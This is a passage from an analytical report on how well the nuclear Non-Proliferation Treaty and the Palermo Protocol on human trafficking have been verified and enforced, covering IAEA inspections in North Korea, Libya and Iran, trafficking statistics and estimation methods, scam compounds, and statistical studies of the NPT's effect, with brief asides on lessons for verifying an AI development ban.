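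American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold hidden waste that might have settled the question. The IAEA demanded access in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, but China opposed sanctions and the Council only urged North Korea to comply.

The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Under the agreement, North Korea could put off the full accounting of its past work. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, during which North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon.

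In October 2002 the Bush administration accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and stopped the oil deliveries soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors, removed their seals and cameras, and left the treaty in January 2003. It separated plutonium from the 8,000 fuel rods the inspectors had been watching and tested a bomb in October 2006, fourteen years after the IAEA caught its false declaration.

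The inspectors did much worse at detecting uranium enrichment. The outside world learned the scale of North Korea's enrichment work only in 2010, when the government showed a hall of centrifuges to a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker.

### Libya and the Khan network

North Korea obtained some of its centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan, who had helped build Pakistan's bomb and later sold the same technology abroad. Khan's associates ran the business through companies in Dubai and bought or made parts in countries including Malaysia, Turkey, Switzerland and South Africa. Iran became a customer in 1987. A letter found in Iraq suggests that someone acting for Khan offered Iraq help in 1990, though Iraq apparently suspected a trap.

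Libya was the most ambitious buyer. It had joined the NPT in 1975, and from the early 1980s it imported nuclear material and carried out experiments without reporting either, although inspectors regularly visited its declared research centre. In the late 1990s it began buying from Khan's network. It ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and received drawings of a nuclear weapon.

American and British intelligence services had watched the network for several years. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya was already in secret talks with the two governments about ending its isolation, and in December it announced that it would give up the programme. The IAEA had missed about two decades of violations. It helped verify the dismantling, which went quickly because the Libyan government cooperated. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's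 leader, fell from power in 2011 after a NATO bombing campaign, and North Korea has since cited Libya as a reason to keep its weapons.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let the IAEA question him in person. The NPT could do little against such a network, because Pakistan had not joined and the treaty binds governments. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw private trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Palermo Protocol takes a similar approach to human trafficking.

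### Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970 and began secret enrichment work in the mid-1980s. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003. By November they had established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for eighteen years, including enrichment tests with uranium it had imported from China and never reported. The secret construction at Natanz was not clearly a violation in itself, because Iran's safeguards agreement had long required it to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

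The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which Iran had disclosed to the IAEA only days before. The agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

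In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

| Subject | Limit or monitoring | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of an old model, at Natanz | 10 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
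| Centrifuge manufacturing | Monitoring by the IAEA | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring by the IAEA | 25 years |

Iran also removed the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, and agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. In return, it got relief from nuclear sanctions. The American government estimated that Iran would now need at least a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Monitoring of the centrifuge workshops and the uranium ore was meant to prevent another secret enrichment plant like Natanz, because such a plant would need a supply of centrifuges and uranium.

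The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from two slight overruns on heavy water. In May 2018 President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions. He objected that key limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region.

Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them in stages. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras, so inspectors could no longer track how many centrifuges it was making.

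### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. About 265 kg of that is uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and going from 60 to 90 percent takes relatively little further work. American intelligence agencies had said in March that they did not believe Iran was building a weapon.

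On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces come from the weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

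Inspectors returned later in 2025, but only to sites that the attacks had not damaged. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped all its work in the country and resumed none of it until around the start of June, when it inspected the power reactor at Bushehr. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA (2026), told its board on 8 June that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites.

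Later that month, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The inspections did not go ahead, at least at the bombed sites, and by September the two countries were exchanging strikes again.

On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure.

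Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites when the board met in November 2026. Bushehr was the only plant they had inspected in the previous quarter. The agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but it had not verified Iran's stockpile for about seventeen months.

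The IAEA was also "increasingly concerned" about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the agency about the plant just before the 2025 strikes, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

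The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, criticised the agency for telling its members too little. It said the June report gave less detail about where the uranium might be than Grossi had given journalists, and did not discuss bombed sites linked to weapons work.

### Who is to blame for the lost inspections

The Western governments blame Iran. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that at the November meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspection of the bombed sites. They argue that a country cannot suspend its safeguards duties whenever it chooses, and point out that Iran was failing to answer the agency's questions well before anyone attacked it. In September 2025 the U.S. government complained to the board,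 in its *U.S. Statement* (2025), that Iran had "of its own accord" passed a law restricting cooperation.

Iran blames the interruption of full safeguards on the countries that bombed it. Its nuclear sites were under IAEA safeguards, and the attackers were a recognised nuclear power and a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. The IAEA's report to its board (2026) quotes a February 2026 letter in which Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks and while the threat of more continued. Iran also fears that information from inspections could help its enemies choose targets. In November it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions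 allow, and President Masoud Pezeshkian has said this must be part of a diplomatic agreement.

Each account is convincing for a different period. Iran concealed nuclear work for years and never properly explained the traces, and the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal does not excuse either. But Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits when the United States left, and it produced all of its uranium enriched to 60 percent after that.

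Both the attackers and Iran bear responsibility for the missing stockpile. Inspectors were checking it until the attacks, which ended their access and may have buried or scattered the material. Since then Iran has had chances to let them back in, at least during lulls in the fighting, and has refused. The agency has acknowledged that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation" but insists that Iran must let it verify the material.

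The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. As a result, the rest of the world lost its best information about the uranium those plants had already produced. Other governments may conclude from the strikes that accepting inspectors does not protect a country from attack.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The same dispute had already deadlocked the NPT's Review Conference, which ended on 22 May 2026 after delegates from 130 countries had spent four weeks on a text. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was paragraph 15 of the final draft, which said that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

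Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward, so no country had to block it openly. Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

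At the 2015 NPT review conference, the United States blocked agreement because of a dispute over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, Russia objected to passages about its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) argues that NPT review conferences should not focus on regional disputes like these, even if they cannot ignore them.

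The conferences work by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others would accept. The failures are therefore better evidence of the worst dispute at the time than of the general level of support for the treaty. The treaty also survived failed conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005, but this is the first time three in a row have failed. Russia and the United States, two of the treaty's original sponsors, each blocked or helped block one of the last three texts.

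### Has any state built a bomb under safeguards?

No state appears to have built a nuclear weapon while under NPT safeguards, as the treaty's defenders often say, but North Korea may be an exception. American intelligence agencies judged in the 1990s that it had probably made one or two bombs from plutonium it had failed to declare. If they were right, it built them while a member of the treaty, possibly after its safeguards agreement took effect. Nobody has confirmed that those bombs existed, and North Korea's first nuclear test came after it left the treaty.

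The statement is also less impressive than it sounds. India, Israel and Pakistan never accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and South Africa did so only after dismantling its bombs. North Korea is not counted because it left the treaty before testing. Iraq and Syria count as successes for safeguards, although it took a war to stop Iraq, and Israeli aircraft destroyed a secret reactor in Syria in 2007.

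The evidence better supports the narrower claim that safeguards deter cheating at declared sites. No government is known to have taken a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium from a declared site that inspectors were monitoring. Iraq planned to, but ran out of time. The other violators either built secret plants, which cost more and took longer than misusing declared ones, or waited until they had expelled the inspectors. However, some governments may never have wanted to cheat at declared sites. Anyone designing inspections of declared AI computing centres would face the same problem of finding undeclared ones.

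### Failures to detect and failures to respond

| Country | Secret work began | Exposed | First exposed by | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | About 1982 | 1991 | Inspectors with special powers after a war | UN inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | About 1989 | 1992 | IAEA samples | Freeze from 1994 to 2002, nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iran | About 1985 | 2002 | Exiled opposition group | Sanctions, the 2015 deal, then war |
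| Libya | Early 1980s | 2003 | American and British intelligence | Libya gave up the programme |
| Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence | Israel bombed the reactor |

Routine safeguards failed to detect the secret work in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria for six to about twenty years. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors stronger powers, was meant to fix this, but it was not in force in any of the five countries when their secret work came to light. The record therefore doesn't clearly show how well the protocol would work against a determined cheat. No such programme has surfaced in a country applying it, which may mean that the protocol deters cheating or that countries planning to cheat avoid it.

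Governments failed to use the inspectors' warning about North Korea. The Security Council had an accurate report from inspectors in 1993, thirteen years before the country's first nuclear test, but did not impose sanctions until 2006. The Council took no action on Syria's case, which reached it in 2011. Iraq and Libya did disarm, but Iraq had just lost a war and Libya wanted better relations with the West.

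China and Russia can use their vetoes in the UN Security Council to protect a violator, and the United States can do the same for its friends. The Baruch Plan would have removed the veto in such cases. The 2015 Iran deal included a partial solution, known as snapback. If any of the powers in the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return.

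Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful and said they would not recognise the sanctions. They could not block the decision under snapback, but enforcing the sanctions still depended on their cooperation.

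## Trafficking statistics since the Palermo Protocol

IAEA inspectors start from a government's declaration of its nuclear material and look for discrepancies. Human trafficking has no comparable record, because traffickers hide their victims and many victims never go to the police. Nobody knows how many victims there were when governments signed the Palermo Protocol in 2000, or how many there are now.

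There are two indirect measures of whether trafficking has fallen since the Palermo Protocol. Governments count the victims they detect, and researchers estimate prevalence, the true number of victims at a given time. Both measures have mostly risen, but they could have risen even if trafficking had declined.

### The UN's count of detected victims

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published its latest Global Report on Trafficking in Persons on 30 November 2026. Governments detected about as many victims in 2024 as in 2022, while convictions of traffickers rose by 24 percent, according to Xinhua's *UN agency urges technological adaptability to combat human trafficking* (2026). Desdemona Despair's *UN report* (2026), a blog's copy of the UNODC announcement, adds that the statistics come from 152 countries that together have more than 95 percent of the world's population.

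Of the victims detected in 2024, 40 percent were trafficked for sexual exploitation and 38 percent for forced labour. Traffickers forced another 8 percent to commit crimes, such as online fraud. They exploited 58 percent of the victims in the same country where they had recruited them.

The total stayed level, but the makeup of the detected victims changed greatly. Relative to population, governments detected 78 percent more girls in sexual exploitation in 2024 than in 2019, and 62 percent more men in all forms of trafficking. Both rates rose by 12 or 13 percent between 2022 and 2024, so detections of other groups must have fallen, probably including detections of adult women. Girls now make up 33 percent of detected victims of sexual exploitation, up from 23 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Traffickers increasingly target girls online, UN report finds* (2026).

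UNODC attributes the increase in recorded girl victims partly to recruitment through social media and messaging apps, and partly to poverty and weakening social ties. This may be right, but online recruitment also leaves messages that the police can find. Cases involving children are also easier to prove, because under the Protocol prosecutors don't have to show that the trafficker used force or deception. The number of girls recorded could therefore have grown faster than the number exploited.

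The rise in convictions is also ambiguous. UNODC takes it as a sign that national authorities have become better at detecting and prosecuting trafficking, but some of the rise may come from courts catching up on cases that the pandemic delayed.

### Why more detections can mean less trafficking

The number of detected victims equals the number of victims multiplied by the share that the authorities find. Suppose a country has one million victims and its police find 1 percent of them, or 10,000. Some years later, the number of victims has fallen to 500,000, but better training has raised the detection rate to 3 percent. The police now record 15,000 cases, so the official statistics show a 50 percent increase even though trafficking has halved.

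This makes the Palermo Protocol particularly hard to judge, because it requires governments to make trafficking a crime and to train police, immigration officers and other officials to prevent it. A government that complies will probably detect more victims at first, even if the new law deters some traffickers.

Governments detected far fewer trafficking victims in 2020, during the pandemic, but the numbers largely recovered the following year. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2025), a methods report by the UN's labour and migration agencies (ILO and IOM) and the anti-slavery group Walk Free, describes a similar drop in the cases that aid organisations recorded. New cases of adults in forced commercial sex fell from an average of 669 a year to 152. Lockdowns may have stopped some exploitation, but they also kept aid workers from reaching victims.

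News coverage often ignores the distinction between detected victims and actual trafficking. Reuters' *Human trafficking rises sharply after dropping during pandemic, UN says* (2024) reported a 25 percent increase in *known* victims between 2019 and 2022. The UN Information Service (2024) put the increase in detected victims of forced labour at 47 percent over the same three years. Forced labour itself is unlikely to have grown by almost half in that time.

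There is also no baseline from before the treaty. UNODC started collecting these data in 2003, according to its *Global Report on Trafficking in Persons* (2024), and the Protocol took effect that December. Many countries had no specific crime of trafficking until they joined the Protocol, so their police could not record cases under that name.

### Estimating forced labour from household surveys

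Surveys can reach people whom the police never meet. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, bases its global estimates of forced labour mainly on interviews in people's homes or by telephone. For the most recent estimates, for 2021, the polling company Gallup interviewed 77,914 people in 68 countries. Interviewers also asked about their spouses, parents, children and siblings, which extended the sample to 628,598 people.

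The questions covered whether anyone had forced the person to work, how the employer had stopped them from refusing or leaving, and when and for how long this happened. The researchers counted an adult as a victim if the work was involuntary, someone had imposed or threatened a penalty, and it had happened in the past five years.

This gives the number of people who were in forced labour at some point in five years. To get the average number at any one time, the researchers multiply this total by the average share of the period that victims spent in forced labour. For example, if five people spent an average of three of the five years in forced labour, the average number at any one time was 5 × 3/5 = 3.

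Surveys find too few cases of forced commercial sex or of children in forced labour. The researchers estimate these from the records of victims whom aid organisations have helped, using the ratio of such cases to adults in other forced labour. For forced labour that governments impose, such as abusive prison work, they rely on official and news reports. ILO, Walk Free and IOM's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022) gives these results:

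| Type of forced labour | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Private, outside the sex industry | 16.0 million | 17.3 million |
| Commercial sexual exploitation | 4.8 million | 6.3 million |
| Imposed by governments | 4.1 million | 3.9 million |
| Total | 24.9 million | 27.6 million |

Much of the increase in the total comes from population growth. The rate of forced labour rose only from 3.4 to 3.5 per thousand people worldwide. The often-quoted figure of 50 million people in "modern slavery" includes 22 million in forced marriages as well as those in forced labour.

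None of these is an estimate of trafficking. Someone can be in forced labour without having been trafficked, and a recruiter can commit trafficking before any exploitation begins. The three organisations acknowledge that nobody knows how far forced labour and trafficking overlap.

Another weakness is that the surveyed countries contain only 37.4 percent of the world's population. There was no survey in China, and the researchers discarded the surveys from India and Pakistan because the pandemic had disrupted the fieldwork. As a result, coverage was lowest in Asia and the Pacific, at 22.5 percent, although the region accounts for 15.1 million of the 27.6 million people in the estimate.

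A statistical model estimates the figures for countries that were not surveyed. To test it, the researchers removed one surveyed country at a time and used the model to predict its result. The typical error was 94 percent as large as the average country's estimate, so the model is nearly useless for a single country. The errors mostly cancel out across the world, and removing a country changed the global total by only about 1 percent. However, this test cannot show whether the model is right about China, which is unlike any country in the sample.

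The definition of forced labour is also broad. An adult whose boss made them work unwanted overtime by threatening to fire them can meet the criteria, and about one in five people in forced labour reported a threat of dismissal. The researchers reply that such threats can be coercive for someone with no other way to live, and an international conference of labour statisticians endorsed guidelines in 2018 that include them. The researchers also treat a refusal to answer certain questions as a sign of forced labour, which could inflate the estimate.

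Other choices make the figures too low. The surveys leave out prisons, migrant detention centres, displacement camps and countries at war, where forced labour may be more common. People may also not know, or not admit, what happened to their relatives. In the same surveys, 12.1 of every thousand respondents reported a forced marriage of their own, but they reported one for only 2.7 of every thousand siblings.

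### Comparing one estimate with the next

The ILO's first estimate, in 2005, was 12.3 million people in forced labour, and its second, in 2012, was 20.9 million. These two estimates came from published reports of forced labour, while the last two came mainly from surveys, so comparing them does not establish that forced labour has more than doubled since the Protocol, even though the estimates have.

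Even the 2016 and 2021 estimates are "not truly comparable", according to the 2025 methods report. To allow for the changes, the report recalculates the 2021 figure for adults in private forced labour outside the sex industry, using the old method and set of countries. The result is 15.2 million, compared with 13.0 million in 2016. (The report's text gives the increase as 2.7 million, but its table shows 2.2 million.) The report says the comparison gives some confidence that the rise was real.

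The published estimates of forced marriage rose by 6.6 million, but the increase was 1.2 million on the same like-for-like basis. More than four-fifths of the apparent growth came from surveying additional countries.

How Gallup conducted the interviews may matter even more. Its face-to-face surveys from before the pandemic imply 19.0 million adults in private forced labour outside the sex industry, while its later telephone surveys imply 10.8 million. The two groups of surveys covered different countries, and workplace closures during the pandemic probably freed some workers. Even so, the gap of more than 8 million is almost four times the increase the researchers found since 2016.

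The 2021 estimate also partly describes the period before 2016, because someone interviewed in 2017 could report forced labour from as far back as 2012. The estimate for children in private forced labour outside the sex industry fell from about 3.0 million to 1.3 million between the two editions, while the adult figure rose. Those numbers depend on aid organisations' case records, so they are not reliable evidence that child exploitation fell by more than half.

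The estimates are weak evidence that forced labour rose somewhat between the mid-2010s and 2021. They provide no evidence that it fell, though they cannot rule out a modest fall.

### Inferring hidden victims from overlapping lists

Multiple systems estimation uses lists of known victims to infer how many others there are. Biologists developed the basic idea to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

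Suppose the police in a city know of 200 victims and a charity knows of 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The police therefore know 30 of the charity's 150 victims, or 20 percent. If they also know 20 percent of all victims, the total is 1,000:

total = (police list × charity list) ÷ overlap = (200 × 150) ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 320 different people, so the other 680 are hidden.

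In principle, this solves the problem with counting detections. If the police work twice as hard and find 400 victims, they should also find twice as many of the people the charity knows. The overlap then grows to 60, and the estimate stays at 1,000.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not affect a person's chance of being on the other. But police often refer victims to charities. If that raised the overlap from 30 to 60 without changing the length of either list, the estimate would fall to 500. Victims who fear deportation may go to a charity to avoid the police. If that cut the overlap to 15, the estimate would rise to 2,000.

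With three or more lists, statisticians can measure some of these connections and correct for them. But they have no data on people on none of the lists, so they must assume that the patterns among known victims hold for hidden ones. A victim locked in a private house may have almost no chance of appearing on any list. The overlaps between lists are also often small, so a few mistakes in matching names can change the result considerably.

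The statistician Bernard Silverman used the method for the British government in 2014. Police, local authorities, charities and others had listed 2,744 potential victims in 2013, and from these lists he estimated that the country had 10,000 to 13,000. British officials and charities referred fewer than 2,000 potential victims to the government's support system in 2013 and more than 19,000 in 2024, which exceeds his estimate of the 2013 total. Trafficking may have grown, his estimate may have been too low, or officials may now refer people they would once have overlooked. Many of those referred in 2024 also said that their exploitation took place abroad.

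Defenders of the method argue that even a rough range is better than treating the number of known victims as the total. That is reasonable for a single country with good records, but the method is much less useful for measuring a worldwide trend, because most governments do not keep several lists that researchers can match.

### Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

Since about 2020, criminal groups in Southeast Asia have developed a new form of trafficking on a large scale, even though nearly all the governments there had promised to suppress trafficking. Recruiters advertise office jobs on social media, often to graduates who speak English. When the recruits arrive, guards take their passports and phones, lock them in a compound and force them to defraud strangers online. The UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026) describes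 torture, sexual abuse and food deprivation.

In 2023 the UN Human Rights Office estimated that cyber-scam operations held about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia. By February 2026 its estimate was at least 300,000 people from 66 countries, according to JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations a ‘wicked problem’*. In July IOM head Amy Pope said victims came from more than 80 countries (UN News, 2026). These estimates cover different areas and depend on patchy information, so they are poor evidence of how fast the problem has grown.

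The business is very profitable. UNODC estimates that online scams earned criminals in the region $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. The lower figure works out to $60,000 per worker for 300,000 workers, though this is only a rough guide because some workers are there willingly and the figures are from different years. Investigators have documented recruitment fees of $500 to $7,000 per victim, which an operator could recover within weeks. Gangs have copied the model in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia.

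Official statistics capture very little of this. UNODC counts tens of thousands of detected victims worldwide each year, so the 8 percent in forced crime amount to several thousand people at most. Bastión's *Trata de personas* (2026) gives one reason, quoting the 2026 UNODC report as saying that people forced to run scams are largely treated as criminals. When police raid a compound and charge the workers with fraud, the workers enter the statistics as fraudsters rather than trafficking victims.

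Many of the compounds are clusters of large buildings that satellites can photograph, and they survive because officials and armed groups protect them. Survivors told the UN Human Rights Office that border officials had helped recruiters and that police had threatened and extorted them. ICAT (2026), the UN's coordinating group on trafficking, calls corruption and official complicity "key enabling factors". In Myanmar, several of the largest compounds stand on land near the Thai border that a Karen militia controls. The United States imposed sanctions on that militia and its leader in May 2025.

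Officials also protect kinds of trafficking other than scams. According to allAfrica (2026), UNODC examined more than 120 cases of trafficking-related corruption involving almost 80 countries and concluded that large-scale trafficking depends on corruption. In one case, a Chilean police officer at the border helped a trafficker bring in Peruvians for sexual exploitation. These cases show how corruption helps traffickers evade the laws that the Protocol requires, but they cannot show how often trafficking happens without corruption.

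Governments put much more pressure on the compounds in 2025 and 2026:

- In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to several towns across the border in Myanmar. Militias there then released about 7,000 people, many of whom waited for weeks in crowded camps to go home.
- In October 2025 Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and more than 1,500 people fled to Thailand.
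- The same month, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and American prosecutors moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. The company denies running scam compounds. Cambodia arrested its chairman, Chen Zhi, in January 2026 and sent him to China.

These actions freed thousands of people and cost some operators a great deal of money, but there is little sign that they reduced the industry as a whole. The 7,000 people released in February 2025 equaled about 2 percent of the number the UN believed were still captive a year later. An earlier campaign had a larger local effect. In late 2023, the compounds in one part of northern Myanmar collapsed under Chinese pressure and during a rebel offensive. The authorities there handed more than 40,000 suspects to China, but many operators moved elsewhere in the region.

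The UN Human Rights Office warns against relying on crackdowns alone, because victims can be arrested or stranded without documents. Worldwide policing also operates on a much smaller scale than the compounds. INTERPOL's *Over 1,000 arrested in global crackdown on human trafficking networks* (2026) describes an operation against all kinds of trafficking that identified just over 2,000 victims across 59 countries.

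### Judging a ban on what private people do

The Palermo Protocol has not ended trafficking. Even if the ILO's estimate of forced labour were several times too high, and only some of the victims were trafficked, the number would still be very large. The incentive to break the law is also strong. The ILO estimates that forced labour generates $236 billion in illegal profits a year (Africanews, 2024), or about $10,000 for each person in private forced labour.

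These statistics are too crude to show whether trafficking would be worse without the Protocol. A switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews coincided with a 43 percent drop in the estimate, so the Protocol could have cut forced labour by a fifth without anyone noticing. The statistics therefore give little support to critics who cite rising detections as proof of failure or to governments that cite rising convictions as proof of success. Comparisons between countries with stronger and weaker laws can show somewhat more, including whether ratification changed laws and convictions.

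Child labour is spread across millions of private households and businesses, yet it can be tracked and has declined. UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025) reports a fall of almost 50 percent since 2000. Ordinary surveys find plenty of cases because child labour is far more common than forced labour and families have less reason to hide it. Rising incomes and school attendance probably explain much of the decline, so it is not clear evidence that treaties against child labour work. But it suggests that trafficking lacks a clear trend partly because it is hard to measure, and that policy can affect wrongdoing in private settings.

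The scam compounds are a different kind of failure. Outsiders know where many of them are, and better detection would not close them while local officials or militias profit from keeping them open. The Protocol provides no remedy when a government is unwilling to police its own territory or does not control it.

A ban on AI development that small private groups could carry out in secret would raise both difficulties. A rise in recorded violations could mean that the ban was failing or that inspectors were getting better at finding them. Governments could better tell which if they measured the activity before the ban took effect and used the same method afterwards, which nobody did for trafficking.

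## Statistical studies of the NPT's effect

Building a nuclear weapon takes large plants and years of work, so researchers can list the world's weapons programmes with far more confidence than anyone can count trafficking victims. These lists show that NPT members pursued the bomb less often than other states. This alone doesn't show that the treaty caused the difference, because each state chose whether to join, and those that didn't want the bomb may have been more likely to do so.

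### How a useless treaty can look effective

Suppose 20 out of 100 states want nuclear weapons. Half of those 20 will pursue the bomb whether or not they join a treaty against it, and none of the other 80 will. The states that want the bomb are warier of the treaty, so only 10 of the 20 join, compared with 76 of the other 80. Of the ten states that go on to pursue the bomb, five are members and five are not.

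| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Want the bomb | 10 | 10 |
| Do not want it | 76 | 4 |
| Total | 86 | 14 |
| Pursue the bomb | 5 | 5 |
| Share that pursue it | 6 percent | 36 percent |

Here the treaty changed nothing, but a researcher who saw only the bottom rows might conclude that joining cuts a state's chance of pursuing the bomb by about five-sixths. This false appearance of success is a selection effect. It arises because states already willing to comply are more likely to join.

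The illusion disappears if the researcher knows which states want the bomb. Among the states that wanted it, half of the members and half of the non-members pursued it. But governments hide such wishes, so a study of the NPT's effect can be no more reliable than its estimate of what each government wanted before joining.

Many sceptics think selection explains most of the NPT's apparent success. Danny Bressler, who wrote the CSIS essay that judged the treaty probably useful, says they see it as screening states without constraining them. The treaty's defenders point to inspections, and say membership gives nuclear power plant operators a reason to lobby against a weapons programme that could disrupt their business.

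### Comparing similar members and non-members

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the best-known attempt to separate the two explanations. Its data cover 1970 to 2000, and each observation is a "country-year", such as Egypt in 1975.

Fuhrmann and Lupu first estimated how willing each state was to bind itself by treaty from its record of joining other agreements, much as political scientists place legislators on a scale according to their votes. A state that joins most treaties would probably have joined the NPT too, so its membership is weak evidence about its nuclear plans. They then combined this estimate with other information about each state to calculate how likely it was to have ratified the NPT by a given year.

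They then matched member and non-member country-years that were similar on these measures, and ran a regression on the matched sample to adjust for the remaining differences. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a second essay by Bressler, gives their main result. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for a non-member and 1.14 percent for a member. Members were also less likely to acquire weapons.

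The difference is a cut of about 83 percent, almost the same as the false cut in the imaginary example, so its size is little help in judging whether it is real. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result deserves more weight than a raw comparison because they adjusted for some of the differences between members and non-members, but its reliability depends on how much they missed.

An imperfect adjustment can leave most of the treaty's false effect in place. Suppose researchers in the imaginary world cannot see which states want the bomb, but can see which have a dangerous neighbour. Sixteen of the 20 states that want the bomb have one, as do 20 of the other 80. If states join the treaty at the same rates as before, 27 of the 36 with dangerous neighbours are members. Four of those 27 members pursue the bomb (15 percent), compared with four of the nine non-members (44 percent). Among states without a dangerous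 neighbour, the rates are 2 percent for members and 20 percent for non-members. The useless treaty still appears to work in both groups, even though the researchers have adjusted for what they can observe.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to reverse the direction of their finding, and Bressler reports that it would have to be quite large. A minor omission, such as a slightly wrong measure of wealth, is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole result. The test does less to rule out the desire for nuclear weapons, which could easily be a very large influence, since a government that doesn't want the bomb has no reason to pursue it. Fuhrmann and Lupu's measures surely capture part of that desire, but nobody knows how much.

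### Why earlier studies disagreed

Fuhrmann and Lupu also tabulated 13 quantitative studies that examined the NPT. Six found that members were less likely to proliferate. The other seven found mixed results or no statistically significant relationship. None found a clear tendency for the treaty to make proliferation more likely.

Seven mixed or null results do not show that the treaty failed, because there have been so few weapons programmes that a study could easily miss a real effect. Thirty years of Swiss restraint, for example, are not thirty independent tests of the NPT. A data set may therefore contain thousands of country-years but far fewer separate decisions to start a programme.

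With so few cases, reclassifying one or two countries can change the result. Many researchers say Argentina pursued a bomb while it was outside the treaty, but it may never have wanted one. If researchers in the imaginary example decided that two of the five non-member programmes had been peaceful, the non-members' rate would fall from 36 percent to 21 percent. Bressler warns that small changes like these can alter a study's main finding.

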